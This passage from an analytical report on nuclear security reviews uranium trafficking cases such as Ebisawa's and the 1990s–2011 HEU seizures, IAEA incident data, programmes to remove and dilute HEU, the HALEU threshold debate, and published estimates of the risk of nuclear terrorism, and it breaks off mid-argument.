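The best-known recent prosecution under American law began as a drugs investigation. Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors describe as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates, was negotiating drug and weapons deals with an undercover agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In early 2020 he told the agent that he had a large quantity of nuclear material to sell. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty to Nuclear Materials Trafficking*, he sent photographs of rocks beside Geiger counters and kept asking for help selling it. The agent eventually offered him a buyer, who was part of the operation and posing as an Iranian general.

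In February 2022 an associate of Ebisawa's claimed that the leader of an insurgent group in Myanmar had more than 2,000 kilograms of thorium and 100 kilograms of uranium available. Money from the sale was to pay for the insurgents' weapons. In a hotel room in Thailand, the associate then showed the agent two plastic containers of yellow powder. Thai authorities helped seize the containers, and American agents arrested Ebisawa in New York that April.

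Ebisawa pleaded guilty in January 2025 to six counts, two of them for trafficking nuclear materials across borders and conspiring to do so. In March 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026). The sentence also covers drug, weapons and money laundering crimes, and each of the two drug counts carried a minimum of 10 years, so it is a poor guide to how severely courts would punish nuclear smuggling alone.

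An American laboratory found detectable amounts of uranium, thorium and plutonium in both containers. The powder was much less than Ebisawa had advertised, except that the plutonium's mix of isotopes was, puzzlingly, weapons-grade. That phrase made headlines around the world, but it describes the plutonium's quality, not its quantity, which prosecutors have never published. A specialist guessed "milligrams at the most" in *The Nuclear Materials in the Ebisawa Indictment* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024).

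Robert Kelley, a veteran of the American nuclear weapons complex, was more cautious in a 2025 interview with Trimmer of the research institute SIPRI. He said it was impossible to tell from the indictment whether the samples held a significant amount of plutonium or only stray particles, which old nuclear tests have left almost everywhere. He thought this was by far the most important question to follow up, because even a few grams of plutonium could endanger public health. No one has publicly explained where the plutonium came from. The Lowy Institute's *Myanmar's impossible plutonium puzzle* notes that Myanmar is not known to have a reactor or the other facilities needed to make it.

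There is no public evidence that the samples contained enriched uranium, or that the 100 kilograms existed. This did not help Ebisawa, because the law requires only that the material contain some plutonium or refined uranium. The case is good evidence that American law can reach a Japanese seller of Burmese material in Thailand, but it does little to show that anyone was close to buying the materials for a bomb.

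### The IAEA's incident database

Since 1995 the IAEA has kept a database of cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside the control of regulators. It goes back to 1993 and by the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) give figures that break down as follows:

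| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Unknown | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of the last group are waste disposal accidents, such as a forgotten medical source turning up in a scrapyard. Not all of the 359 are real nuclear smuggling either, because the IAEA includes frauds in which the seller had nothing radioactive.

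The database also records 730 thefts and attempted thefts. More than half the thefts happened during transport. Most of the items reported stolen or lost were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, and thieves often wanted the equipment for resale or scrap. Such thefts matter for the risk of a dirty bomb but have little bearing on the risk of a nuclear explosive. Only about 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material, and the IAEA's summary for 1993–2004 shows that most of this material was natural uranium, depleted uranium or LEU.

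In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before. The IAEA attributes the rise to states reporting old cases late. The IAEA (2025) judged only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

### Seizures of highly enriched uranium

The IAEA (2019) listed 33 incidents with HEU between 1993 and 2018. It linked 12 of them to trafficking or malicious use and could not determine the intent behind another three. The remaining 18 had no such link. Some of these were shipments of scrap metal contaminated with enriched uranium, most recently in 2014. They are a separate worry because somebody had lost track of the material even though nobody had stolen it.

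The IAEA (2017) reported that the trafficking count had reached 12 by the end of 2016, and Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* shows it unchanged three years later. Earlier totals were higher. The IAEA's summary for 1993–2004 listed 18 trafficking cases with HEU or plutonium, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, cites 20 confirmed thefts or losses by 2011. The lists define their cases differently, and the IAEA regrouped its own after 2015, so a lower total in a later year does not mean that fewer cases were found.

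The largest seizures came soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when guards went unpaid and stores had poor records. In December 1994, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU in a car in Prague. Physics Today reports that no one has seized weapons-usable material by the kilogram since that year. Later cases have mostly involved grams.

In early 2006 Georgian authorities caught a Russian man with about 100 grams of weapon-grade uranium. *100 Grams (and Counting...)* (Bronner, 2008) links the case to the ordinary smuggling that flourished around South Ossetia, a breakaway region outside the Georgian government's control. Treaties that oblige governments to prosecute or extradite suspects are of little help in places a government does not control.

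In March 2010, smugglers carried 18 grams of uranium enriched to 89.4% by train from Yerevan to Tbilisi, according to NTI (2013). Their buyer in Georgia was part of a police operation. The packet held about 16 grams of uranium-235, and it would take more than 1,500 such packets to make one IAEA significant quantity. Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, reported that investigators believed it was a sample from a larger stock.

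The most recent publicly known seizure of HEU from smugglers appears to be the one in Moldova in June 2011. Police in the capital, Chisinau, arrested six people who claimed to have 9 kilograms, according to staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The police recovered only a small sample. A former policeman had brought it into the city in a blue shopping bag, the Center for Public Integrity found. *Officials Say Crime Ring Has Uranium* (The Moscow Times, 2011) reported that Moldovan officials believed the gang still had a kilogram, probably in another country. Investigators were looking for a Russian whom they suspected of leading the gang, and for a North African man who they thought had tried to buy the uranium, which would make this one of the few cases with a real customer.

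### How much the seizures reveal

A long run of small seizures might mean that police are catching most of a tiny trade or a small part of a bigger one. Yearly totals can't show which, because they change with the effort put into searching and reporting. Reports of stray material rose between 2003 and 2005 as countries installed radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. A jump in 2006 came from a change in how one country reported, and the rise in 2025 came from old cases.

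Reporting is also voluntary, and only participating governments and a few international bodies can see the individual entries. North Korea, which makes HEU, was not taking part at the end of 2018. Governments can be slow to publish even the cases they confirm. The 2006 seizure in Georgia became widely known only in January 2007. Sokova, Potter and Chuen (2007) recall in *Uranium Smuggling Case* that Russia's defence minister had dismissed the first brief reports of it.

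The seized samples are better evidence than the totals. The Center for Public Integrity found that the uranium seized in 2011 seemed to come from the same restricted military site in Russia as two earlier seizures, the first more than a decade before. All three may trace back to a single theft, which is partly reassuring, but this also suggests that someone kept stolen HEU for years while police recovered only small amounts of it. The sellers may have exaggerated how much they had, and outsiders have no reliable figure from the Russian site to check their claims against.

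Undercover operations distort the record further. Kelley told Trimmer that government stings "have created a market in some cases". A seller who would have given up for lack of customers may keep trying if an apparently rich buyer appears, and in the worst case an offer of millions could prompt a new theft. But a smuggler who knows that any stranger may be a police officer has a strong reason not to advertise. Ebisawa raised the subject himself, so agents did not give him the idea. Although the buyer in Georgia was fake, the HEU was real, and somebody had taken it from a place where it was supposed to be guarded. On balance the stings seem worth running. They identify people who are willing to sell, but they provide very little evidence of how many terrorists want to buy.

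Stings also miss the most dangerous kind of deal, in which a thief works for a customer from the start and would have no reason to approach an undercover agent. They catch people who have to look for a buyer among strangers, and most known traffickers have been amateurs after money. The IAEA acknowledges that it does not know how many sales have succeeded. Kelley knows of no case in which smugglers had anything close to enough material for a nuclear explosive.

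There have been no known HEU seizures since 2011, probably mainly because security has improved and many countries have less HEU to steal. Many of the early cases came from stores with hardly any working security, and Russian sites are now much better protected than in the early 1990s. But cooperation between Russian and Western investigators has also collapsed, so a new case might be harder to detect or trace. Better security also doesn't recover material stolen earlier, and no government has publicly accounted for the kilogram that the Moldovan police were looking for.

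## Reducing the amount of highly enriched uranium in the world

Reducing the number of sites that hold highly enriched uranium (HEU) is one of the most effective ways to reduce the risk of theft, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Thieves cannot steal HEU from a site that no longer has any. Where it remains, guards have to prevent theft every day, and after a single failure the police may need years to find the missing material.

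Moving HEU to another site helps only if the new site is more secure. Diluting it to LEU ends the danger, because a thief would then need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a bomb. Governments often do both, shipping fuel from a small reactor to a large state facility and diluting it there.

In August 2002 some 1,200 soldiers and police guarded a convoy carrying 48 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 80%, from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to the airport. A plane then took it to Russia. The shipment contained about 1.5 times the IAEA's "significant quantity". The fuel was probably more exposed on the road than in storage, but the journey took hours, and the institute would otherwise have had to guard the fuel indefinitely.

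### Converting research reactors

There is little point in removing HEU from a reactor that will need more of it next year, so the first step is usually to convert the reactor to LEU. The difficulty is space. A core needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 whatever the enrichment, and at lower enrichment that uranium-235 comes with much more uranium-238. For a reactor moving from 93% fuel to 19.75% fuel:

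**93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7**

To convert a research reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium (LEU), the operator has to fit nearly five times as much uranium into the same core, which requires denser fuel. Since the 1970s engineers have developed fuels dense enough to convert more than 70 research reactors, according to the conference paper *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), and designers of nearly all new reactors of this kind have chosen LEU.

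The reactors that have yet to convert to less enriched fuel include some of the most powerful, which have compact cores with little spare room. Belgium's nuclear research centre has asked its regulator to let the BR2 reactor run on less enriched fuel (gHale, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, 2026). In Germany, the licence for the FRM II reactor in Munich originally required less enriched fuel by the end of 2010. The manufacturer Framatome has only now made the first trial plates for the new fuel, using depleted uranium (World Nuclear News, *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion*, 2026).

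The NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) lists three American reactors that need a new high-density fuel to convert from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. They are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NRC has yet to approve the fuel.

The National Academies count about 85 facilities worldwide that still operate with HEU, 56 of them in Russia. They also criticise the US Energy Department for funding a new reactor experiment in Idaho that would run on HEU left over from an older research reactor. Using existing material saves money, but no other country had started a civilian activity with HEU for more than ten years, and the department did not formally review how the decision might affect non-proliferation efforts. American officials will find it harder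 to tell a foreign laboratory that HEU is unnecessary while their own government is finding new uses for it.

### Restricting exports

In 1992 Congress added section 134 to the Atomic Energy Act to press foreign operators to convert their reactors to LEU fuel, by cutting off American HEU if they refuse. The NRC may license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if no LEU fuel yet works in that reactor, the operator has promised to switch as soon as one does, and the US government is actively developing such a fuel. An LEU fuel counts as workable if the reactor could still do most of its planned research without a large increase in running costs.

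Section 134 covers only American exports, so foreign reactor operators could still buy HEU from other countries. The Technical University of Munich designed its FRM II reactor for weapon-grade fuel despite American objections, obtained HEU from Russia, and started the reactor in 2004. The section also does not apply to reactors inside the United States. A separate NRC rule from 1986 requires their operators to convert to low-enriched fuel, but only once suitable fuel and federal money are available.

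The policy was hardest to apply to medical isotopes, because a shortage could have delayed treatment. Hospitals use technetium-99m in millions of scans a year, and they can't stockpile it because the molybdenum-99 it comes from decays within days. Producers make molybdenum-99 by putting small pieces of uranium, called targets, into a reactor and then extracting the isotope chemically. For decades, most targets were made of HEU.

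Producers warned that section 134 could threaten supplies of medical isotopes, and in 2005 Congress relaxed it for isotope production in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Congress also asked the National Academies to study whether producers could use LEU instead of HEU. The Academies' 2009 report found that they could, at an average extra cost of probably less than 10%.

Congress then changed course with the American Medical Isotopes Production Act, which became law in January 2013 and ordered an end to HEU exports for medical isotope production after seven years. The act let the Energy Secretary postpone the ban by up to six years if other methods did not produce enough molybdenum-99. The department used two of those years, and the ban took effect in January 2022. The last large producer to convert from HEU, a Belgian company, finished in 2023.

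Isotope producers used about 40–50 kilograms of HEU a year at the turn of the century and now use none, NTI reports. Governments promised in 2012 to complete the change by 2015 but missed that date by eight years. The ban gave companies an incentive to convert that a promise could not, because those that invested in LEU could expect competitors to lose their HEU. The option of an extension also protected patients in case the industry was right about shortages. The same approach would be harder to apply to research reactors, which are more varied and mostly don't sell a product whose price can cover the cost of converting.

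### Sending fuel back to its supplier

The United States and Russia later agreed to take back highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel exported to foreign research reactors during the Cold War. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs American weapons sites, reports that since 1996 it has removed more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries or confirmed its disposal (NNSA, 2026). Russia no longer takes part in the joint work.

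The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 25 countries that have given up all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium over the past two decades. The National Academies list 24 that did so from 2005 to 2018, including Taiwan, and Venezuela, cleared in 2026, would be the 25th.

Ukraine sent away its last HEU in March 2012, and in return the United States paid for a new research facility in Kharkiv that runs on LEU. Russian shelling damaged the facility in 2022. If the HEU had still been in the country, guards would have had to protect it during an invasion, which no government expects a site to withstand on its own.

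Removing Venezuela's uranium was much less important for security. The American energy secretary visited in February 2026, and technicians removed the uranium less than six weeks after their first visit to the site. They took it 100 miles by road to a port, and a British ship delivered it to the United States in early May. The NNSA said the operation had reduced the risk to South America and the United States.

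The shipment contained 13.5 kilograms of uranium "enriched to just above 20%", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). That gives:

**13.5 kilograms × 0.20 = 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235**

**2.7 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.11 significant quantities**

Removing Venezuela's uranium changed the country's legal status much more than it reduced the physical danger. A thief would have needed about nine stocks of that size to reach one significant quantity, and the uranium would still have been far below weapon grade. If the fuel had been enriched to just under 20%, it would have counted as LEU, and Venezuela would not have appeared on any list of countries cleared of HEU.

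Removing Venezuela's remaining reactor fuel was still worthwhile. The reactor closed in 1991, so the country was guarding fuel it had no use for through years of economic collapse. The radiation that once made the fuel hard to handle had been fading for 35 years. The removal also showed how much delay is political. American teams had taken 56 fuel assemblies of American origin from Venezuela in 1998 and 1999, but the remaining fuel, which came from Britain, stayed for another 26 years. Removing it took a few months once both governments wanted it gone.

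### Diluting weapons uranium

Operators dilute HEU by mixing it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. Mixing one kilogram of HEU enriched to 90% with about 20 kilograms of natural uranium makes about 21 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. The fuel retains the energy value of the HEU, so a government can sell it.

The largest programme of this kind, Megatons to Megawatts, began with a 1993 agreement between Russia and the United States. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads and sold it as fuel to American power companies from 1995 to 2013. At its peak, the fuel provided about 10% of American electricity, according to *World-First* (Sinha, 2026). If the HEU averaged 90% uranium-235, it amounted to 18,000 significant quantities.

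That is nearly 70 times the weight of everything the NNSA has removed from other countries or confirmed as disposed of since 1996. It probably did not reduce the risk of terrorism by 70 times as much, because a thief needs only kilograms and Russia still has an estimated 680 tonnes. Diluting part of a large stock may leave just as many buildings to guard, whereas taking the last few kilograms from a university reactor removes a target.

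However, the agreement also benefited security in other ways, by giving Russia's nuclear industry an income when many of its workers and guards were going unpaid and giving Russia a commercial reason to dismantle warheads. Russia chose not to extend the agreement, and relations are now too poor for a successor.

The United States has diluted some of its surplus weapons uranium but kept much of the rest for naval reactors. In 2005, it withdrew another 200 tonnes from its weapons stock and reserved 160 of them for this use.

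More recently the Energy Department has decided to leave some of the diluted uranium at a higher enrichment. PolicyRisk's *DOE plans to turn weapons-grade uranium into advanced reactor fuel* describes a plan to blend HEU into HALEU over two to four years, starting as early as 2025. The Venezuelan uranium will become HALEU too. New reactors need HALEU, and GAO warns that supply may fall short in the near term. But one kilogram of 90% HEU makes less than 5 kilograms of fuel enriched to 19.75%, compared with 21 kilograms at 5%. Dilution to HALEU therefore removes less of the risk, and how much less depends on how dangerous HALEU is in large quantities.

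### What is left

Published counts of the countries that still hold weapons-usable material differ slightly. NTI gives 24. The National Academies gave 22 in 2024, but counted only those with at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, which probably explains most of the difference. Counting HEU alone, the NTI official Laura Holgate put the number at 21, down from 50, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018). These figures depend on what governments make public. NTI says Venezuela was not publicly known to have any such material until it gave up what it had.

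Some of the remaining civilian HEU is in countries that have no pressing use for it but don't want to give it up. The National Academies say that South Africa and Belarus are among the countries from which hundreds of kilograms could be removed. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its HEU, then suspended the deal the next year after the United States imposed sanctions over its treatment of the opposition. South Africa has turned down American requests for years. It gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, and its leaders see little reason to surrender the uranium while the countries asking for it keep hundreds of tonnes.

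Their complaint has some merit, because the effort has largely left military stocks alone. The National Academies point out that no dedicated programme exists to reduce or consolidate military material internationally. Civilian stocks of separated plutonium grew by 51 tonnes in ten years, while HEU stocks slowly declined.

Naval fuel is the largest use of HEU outside weapons. The American navy prefers HEU because it lets a reactor run for the life of a submarine without refuelling. France uses LEU in its submarines and refuels them about every ten years, so a navy can manage without HEU, though it means spending more money and losing some time at sea. Fuel factories, stores and shipments are more realistic targets for terrorists than the fuel in a working submarine. According to the GAO report, the United States is preserving enough HEU for its national security needs until the 2040s. If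 the navy still wants HEU after that, the government will have to start making it again.

Governments have been slow to disclose even their civilian HEU stocks. More than twenty states promised, in a statement the IAEA published as INFCIRC/912, to minimise civilian use of HEU and report regularly on their stocks, with first reports due by 1 May 2017. Norway was the first to comply, in July 2019, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Norway submits first HEU declaration under INFCIRC/912* (2019). It declared less than a kilogram of unirradiated HEU and about 3 kilograms of irradiated HEU at its research reactor sites. The IAEA lists a communication from Australia in January 2020, and in 2024 the National Academies counted only two countries that had released their figures.

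A few other countries publish HEU figures through an older arrangement for reporting civilian plutonium. Germany used it to report 0.42 tonnes of HEU in research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The countries that have disclosed the most complete information under INFCIRC/912 have very little HEU. Australia plans to buy American submarines fuelled with HEU, which the scheme does not cover.

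### Is the 20% line too lax for HALEU?

Converted research reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) enriched to just under 20%, usually in small amounts. Many of the power reactors now under development would need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of it (Lyman, 2025, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*). In June 2024 Edwin Lyman, Scott Kemp and three other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that the 20% threshold was too lax for such amounts, because someone with enough HALEU might be able to use it in a weapon without enriching it further. They called for the American weapons laboratories to assess the danger and for independent experts to check the result. They also favoured keeping reactor fuel enriched below 10–12%.

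The American Nuclear Society, a professional body with more than 10,000 members, published a reply that September. It said that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, that IAEA safeguards worked, and that some types of reactor fuel would be impossible to turn into a weapon. It also objected to the United States changing an international threshold on its own.

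The long record of research reactors is reassuring, but Lyman and his colleagues were worried about larger quantities than those reactors ever had. Safeguards also do little to reduce the risk of terrorism, since they do not stop theft. The society's point about fuel types is more convincing, because some fuels would require much more processing than others and a single limit does not account for that. But this point does not apply to HALEU at the enrichment plant or in the early stages of fuel manufacture, before it has taken its final form.

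The society was also right that other countries matter, since an American limit would not stop Russia or China from selling HALEU reactors. But the United States chose the 20% line on its own in 1954, and other governments followed. The IAEA is in the early stages of revising its security recommendations, which is an obvious opportunity to reconsider the line.

Outsiders cannot settle the central technical question because the relevant assessments are largely classified. Both sides wanted the NNSA to examine it. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, replied in January 2025 that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks and was "finalizing plans" for a National Academies report (Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). The administration changed later that month, and no public version of the report appears to have come out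 since.

American regulators have since moved part of the way towards the critics' position. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed new security rules for Category II material, which includes larger quantities of HALEU. The existing rules date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra protection for fuel plants in Categories I and III, but no fuel plants were in Category II at the time. Only research and test reactors held Category II material, and the NRC documented extra measures for them site by site.

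The proposal would require companies to detect a theft promptly and to delay anyone trying to take material in bulk. Companies could choose how to meet these goals, and the NRC could add or remove measures for a particular site. Bulk theft matters most for HALEU, because the material's danger depends heavily on quantity.

Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, which attacked the wider package of rules but welcomed this part. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) also criticises the NRC for closing the security office it set up after 2001. The same package would cut security exercises at plants with Category I material, including HEU, from four a year to at most three. The NRC argues that this would lighten the burden on the plants without making them less safe.

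The NRC has not proposed to lower the 20% line or to limit how much HALEU a site may hold. It also has not adopted Lyman's proposal to put large amounts of HALEU in Category I, under the same rules as HEU. The choice already affects real plants. *Triso-X Reaches Milestone In Advanced Nuclear Fuel Facility Construction* (Dalton, 2026) reports that in 2026 the NRC issued its first Category II licence for making HALEU fuel, to Triso-X in Tennessee. The plant should process about five tonnes of uranium a year. Even at only 10% enrichment, that uranium would contain 500 kilograms of uranium-235, 50 times the Category II threshold.

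## Have the controls prevented nuclear terrorism?

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear explosive, and there is no public evidence that one has held enough HEU to make one. Many officials and specialists give the controls the credit. Their argument has four steps:

1. A group cannot make a nuclear weapon without HEU or plutonium that a state or a licensed plant has produced.
2. Some groups have wanted a nuclear weapon.
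3. The controls kept the material from them.
4. So the controls deserve credit for the absence of attacks.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that to get the material, a group would need a state's help, a failure of the state's controls, or the state's collapse. The American political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), thinks the danger is hugely exaggerated, but he too wants governments to lock up existing stocks because terrorists cannot make their own. The other three steps are more disputed.

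### Who has tried to get a nuclear weapon

Very few groups are known to have made a sustained effort to carry out nuclear terrorism. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, which Matthew Bunn of Harvard wrote with American and Russian colleagues, names al-Qaeda, groups in Russia's North Caucasus, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Aum had hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists and, by the early 1990s, thousands of followers in Russia. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium. Police later seized notes from one of its leaders that included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. There is no sign that anyone sold the cult nuclear material, and uranium ore would have been little use without an enrichment plant. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent the cult had made itself, on the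 Tokyo underground, killing 13 people.

Al-Qaeda's interest lasted longer. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) describes the group's repeated attempts to buy stolen nuclear material and recruit weapons scientists, as well as documents about nuclear weapons found in its Afghan camps. The evidence for the two best-known episodes is weaker than most retellings suggest.

Al-Qaeda supposedly agreed in Sudan in about 1993 to pay $1.5 million for a cylinder of uranium that turned out to be fake. The story comes from Jamal al-Fadl, who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda before he defected to the Americans. Mueller points out that the man who supposedly bought the cylinder and a Sudanese intelligence agent both say the deal never happened.

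The second is a meeting in Afghanistan in August 2001 between Osama bin Laden and two Pakistani nuclear scientists. Pakistani intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that bin Laden claimed to have some radioactive material and asked how to make a weapon from it. The scientists reportedly told him he could not make one with what he had. They called the talks "academic", though they were in custody at the time and had reason to play them down.

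Mueller also cites the diaries of an al-Qaeda ideologue, who complained that bin Laden had refused to fund work on weapons of mass destruction. This is good evidence that al-Qaeda had no large weapons programme, but weaker evidence that it had no interest in one, since a leader can want a weapon and still think a project too expensive. Bin Laden had said publicly in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty.

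Only a few groups have wanted a nuclear weapon. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates that the number with both the ambition and some chance of success is one or two at a time, and was probably zero before the late 1980s. If that is right, nobody needed the controls to stop nuclear terrorists during the first four decades of the nuclear age, when the superpowers were shipping HEU fuel around the world.

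### Why they failed

Aum was looking for a weapon in Russia at about the time controls there were weakest. The engineer in Podolsk was carrying uranium home in 1992, and by the end of 1994 thieves had got kilograms of HEU as far as Prague. Aum had the money to buy such material but didn't get any. The guards at Russian stores can hardly be the whole reason, because they were not stopping the thefts.

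One explanation for the absence of nuclear terrorism is that buyers and sellers failed to find each other. Each side must worry that the other is a police officer, a swindler or a killer. Bunn knew of no case of stolen HEU or plutonium that appeared to involve a genuine buyer or come near a sale. The Moldovan case of 2011, which came later, may have involved a genuine buyer from North Africa.

The controls help to create the swindles that are often cited as a rival explanation for the absence of nuclear terrorism. Because no honest dealer can offer HEU, a terrorist has to deal with strangers who may be selling junk. If the Sudanese cylinder existed, al-Qaeda lost its money partly because real HEU was so scarce.

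The small number of attempts is harder to explain. Bunn put the number of known attempts to acquire a weapon or material at three to six over fifteen years. He found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment clearly to steal weapons or material. He called this "something of a puzzle", because some research reactors with HEU fuel had very light security at the time. If guards were the main obstacle, there should have been some attacks on the weakest sites, or at least some that guards repelled.

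Mueller reports a partial answer from the American security analyst Michael Levi. A plot that has to get past ten obstacles, with an 80% chance at each, has only about an 11% chance of getting past them all, and a group that understood this might not start. On this view, the controls can deter a plot even though none of them is reliable alone, because the defence has to succeed only once. Some of the groups that "never tried" may have been put off by them, but a group deterred in this way leaves no more trace than one that was never interested.

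Terrorists may also lack the skill. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who has warned about nuclear terrorism since the 1990s, concedes this in *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), where he calls organisation the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". Guns and crowded places are easy to find in the United States, yet no terrorist attack there had killed more than 100 people since September 2001. Whatever explains that probably also helps explain the absence of nuclear attacks. Allison gives most credit for reducing the danger to the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, which had nothing to do with controls on uranium.

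Aum Shinrikyo's other weapons projects suggest that access to material matters a great deal but is not enough by itself. The cult could make a nerve agent because it could buy the chemicals. It also tried to make biological weapons, using organisms that were much less tightly controlled than highly enriched uranium, but killed nobody with them.

Dirty bombs allow another comparison, because the radioactive sources for them are much easier to get. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), for which an American senator polled 85 experts, the average estimate of the probability that a dirty bomb would affect a major portion of a city within ten years was 40%. No such attack has occurred in the more than twenty years since. The Islamic State group (ISIS) controlled Mosul from 2014 to 2017 but never used the powerful cobalt-60 sources for treating cancer that were in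 the city.

Terrorists evidently avoid radiological attacks, or fail at them, for reasons unrelated to uranium controls. They may prefer weapons they know. Some of these reasons must also apply to nuclear explosives. The comparison is imperfect, because a group could reject a dirty bomb for killing few people and still want a weapon that kills many.

The controls only partly explain why terrorists have not acquired enriched uranium. They made it scarce, illegal and dangerous to try to buy, which probably hindered both Aum and al-Qaeda. But few groups sought it, and those that did had other weaknesses.

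### Would a government give terrorists a weapon?

Guards cannot stop a government from giving terrorists a nuclear weapon, but the fear that the weapon would be traced back to it might. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) tested how realistic this fear is by examining a decade of non-nuclear terrorist attacks. When an attack killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally, investigators identified the group responsible 97% of the time. For high-casualty attacks worldwide, the figure was 73%, according to *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, International Security's summary of the research.

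Lieber and Press argue that once the group was identified, it would be easy to identify the government behind it. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and in 2013 only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would consider giving a weapon to terrorists no safer than using it directly.

This is persuasive up to a point, but there are now more possible suspects. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran, also on that list, has since built up the stock of HEU that inspectors can no longer verify. Investigators might now have to choose between several suspects, so they would rely more on analysing the material itself.

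It is also unclear whether threats of punishment are credible. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Allison notes that less than a year later the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for steps to dismantle North Korea's own reactor. That is a bad precedent for punishing nuclear sales, but no American president would treat the destruction of a city so lightly, and the North Korean leadership presumably knows this.

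The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) states in its title that the danger persists. Deterring governments from a handoff does not prevent theft. The threat of retaliation may not deter the terrorists either. According to the National Academies, ISIS and some American extremist groups want retaliation because they hope it will start a wider war.

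### Four estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism differ enormously:

| Estimate | Event | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | Personal judgement | More than 50% in ten years |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone, including a government | Poll of 85 experts | Average 29%, median 20%, in ten years |
| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | Formula with estimated inputs | 29% in ten years |
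| Mueller, 2010 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | Multiplying the odds at 20 obstacles | One in a million, or far less, per attempt |

Allison did not calculate his figure. He wrote in 2004 that an attack was "more likely than not" within a decade "on the current path". Mueller objects that such a condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because if no attack happens, the forecaster can say that the path changed. To his credit, Allison also bet $51 on his forecast against his colleagues' $49, and lost.

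The survey's average looks precise but has a weak basis. Senator Richard Lugar and his staff picked 132 experts they knew, and 85 replied, including Allison. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a few high ones pulled the average well above the median. Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that most later works citing it ignored the warning. The experts also overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four more within ten years, but only North Korea did.

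Bunn shows all the working. He supposes that two groups are capable of an attack and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year, which gives six attempts a decade. They might use outsiders, insiders, the black market or a friendly state. Weighting each route by how often terrorists would choose it, one attempt in five succeeds. The group then has a 40% chance of producing a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering it:

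**Chance that one attempt leads to an attack: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056**

**Chance of at least one attack in six attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29**

Bunn calls these inputs "one plausible set" and invites readers to change them. He says the known attempts would support a rate of only 10–20% a year for each group, unless many others went undetected. At that rate, his estimate falls from 29% to between 11% and 21%. He also points out that the 29% matches the survey's average by chance, so neither number confirms the other.

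Mueller lists twenty obstacles, including finding a poorly protected source, keeping every insider loyal and recruiting specialists who don't talk. He gives the terrorists a 50% chance at each, which he considers generous:

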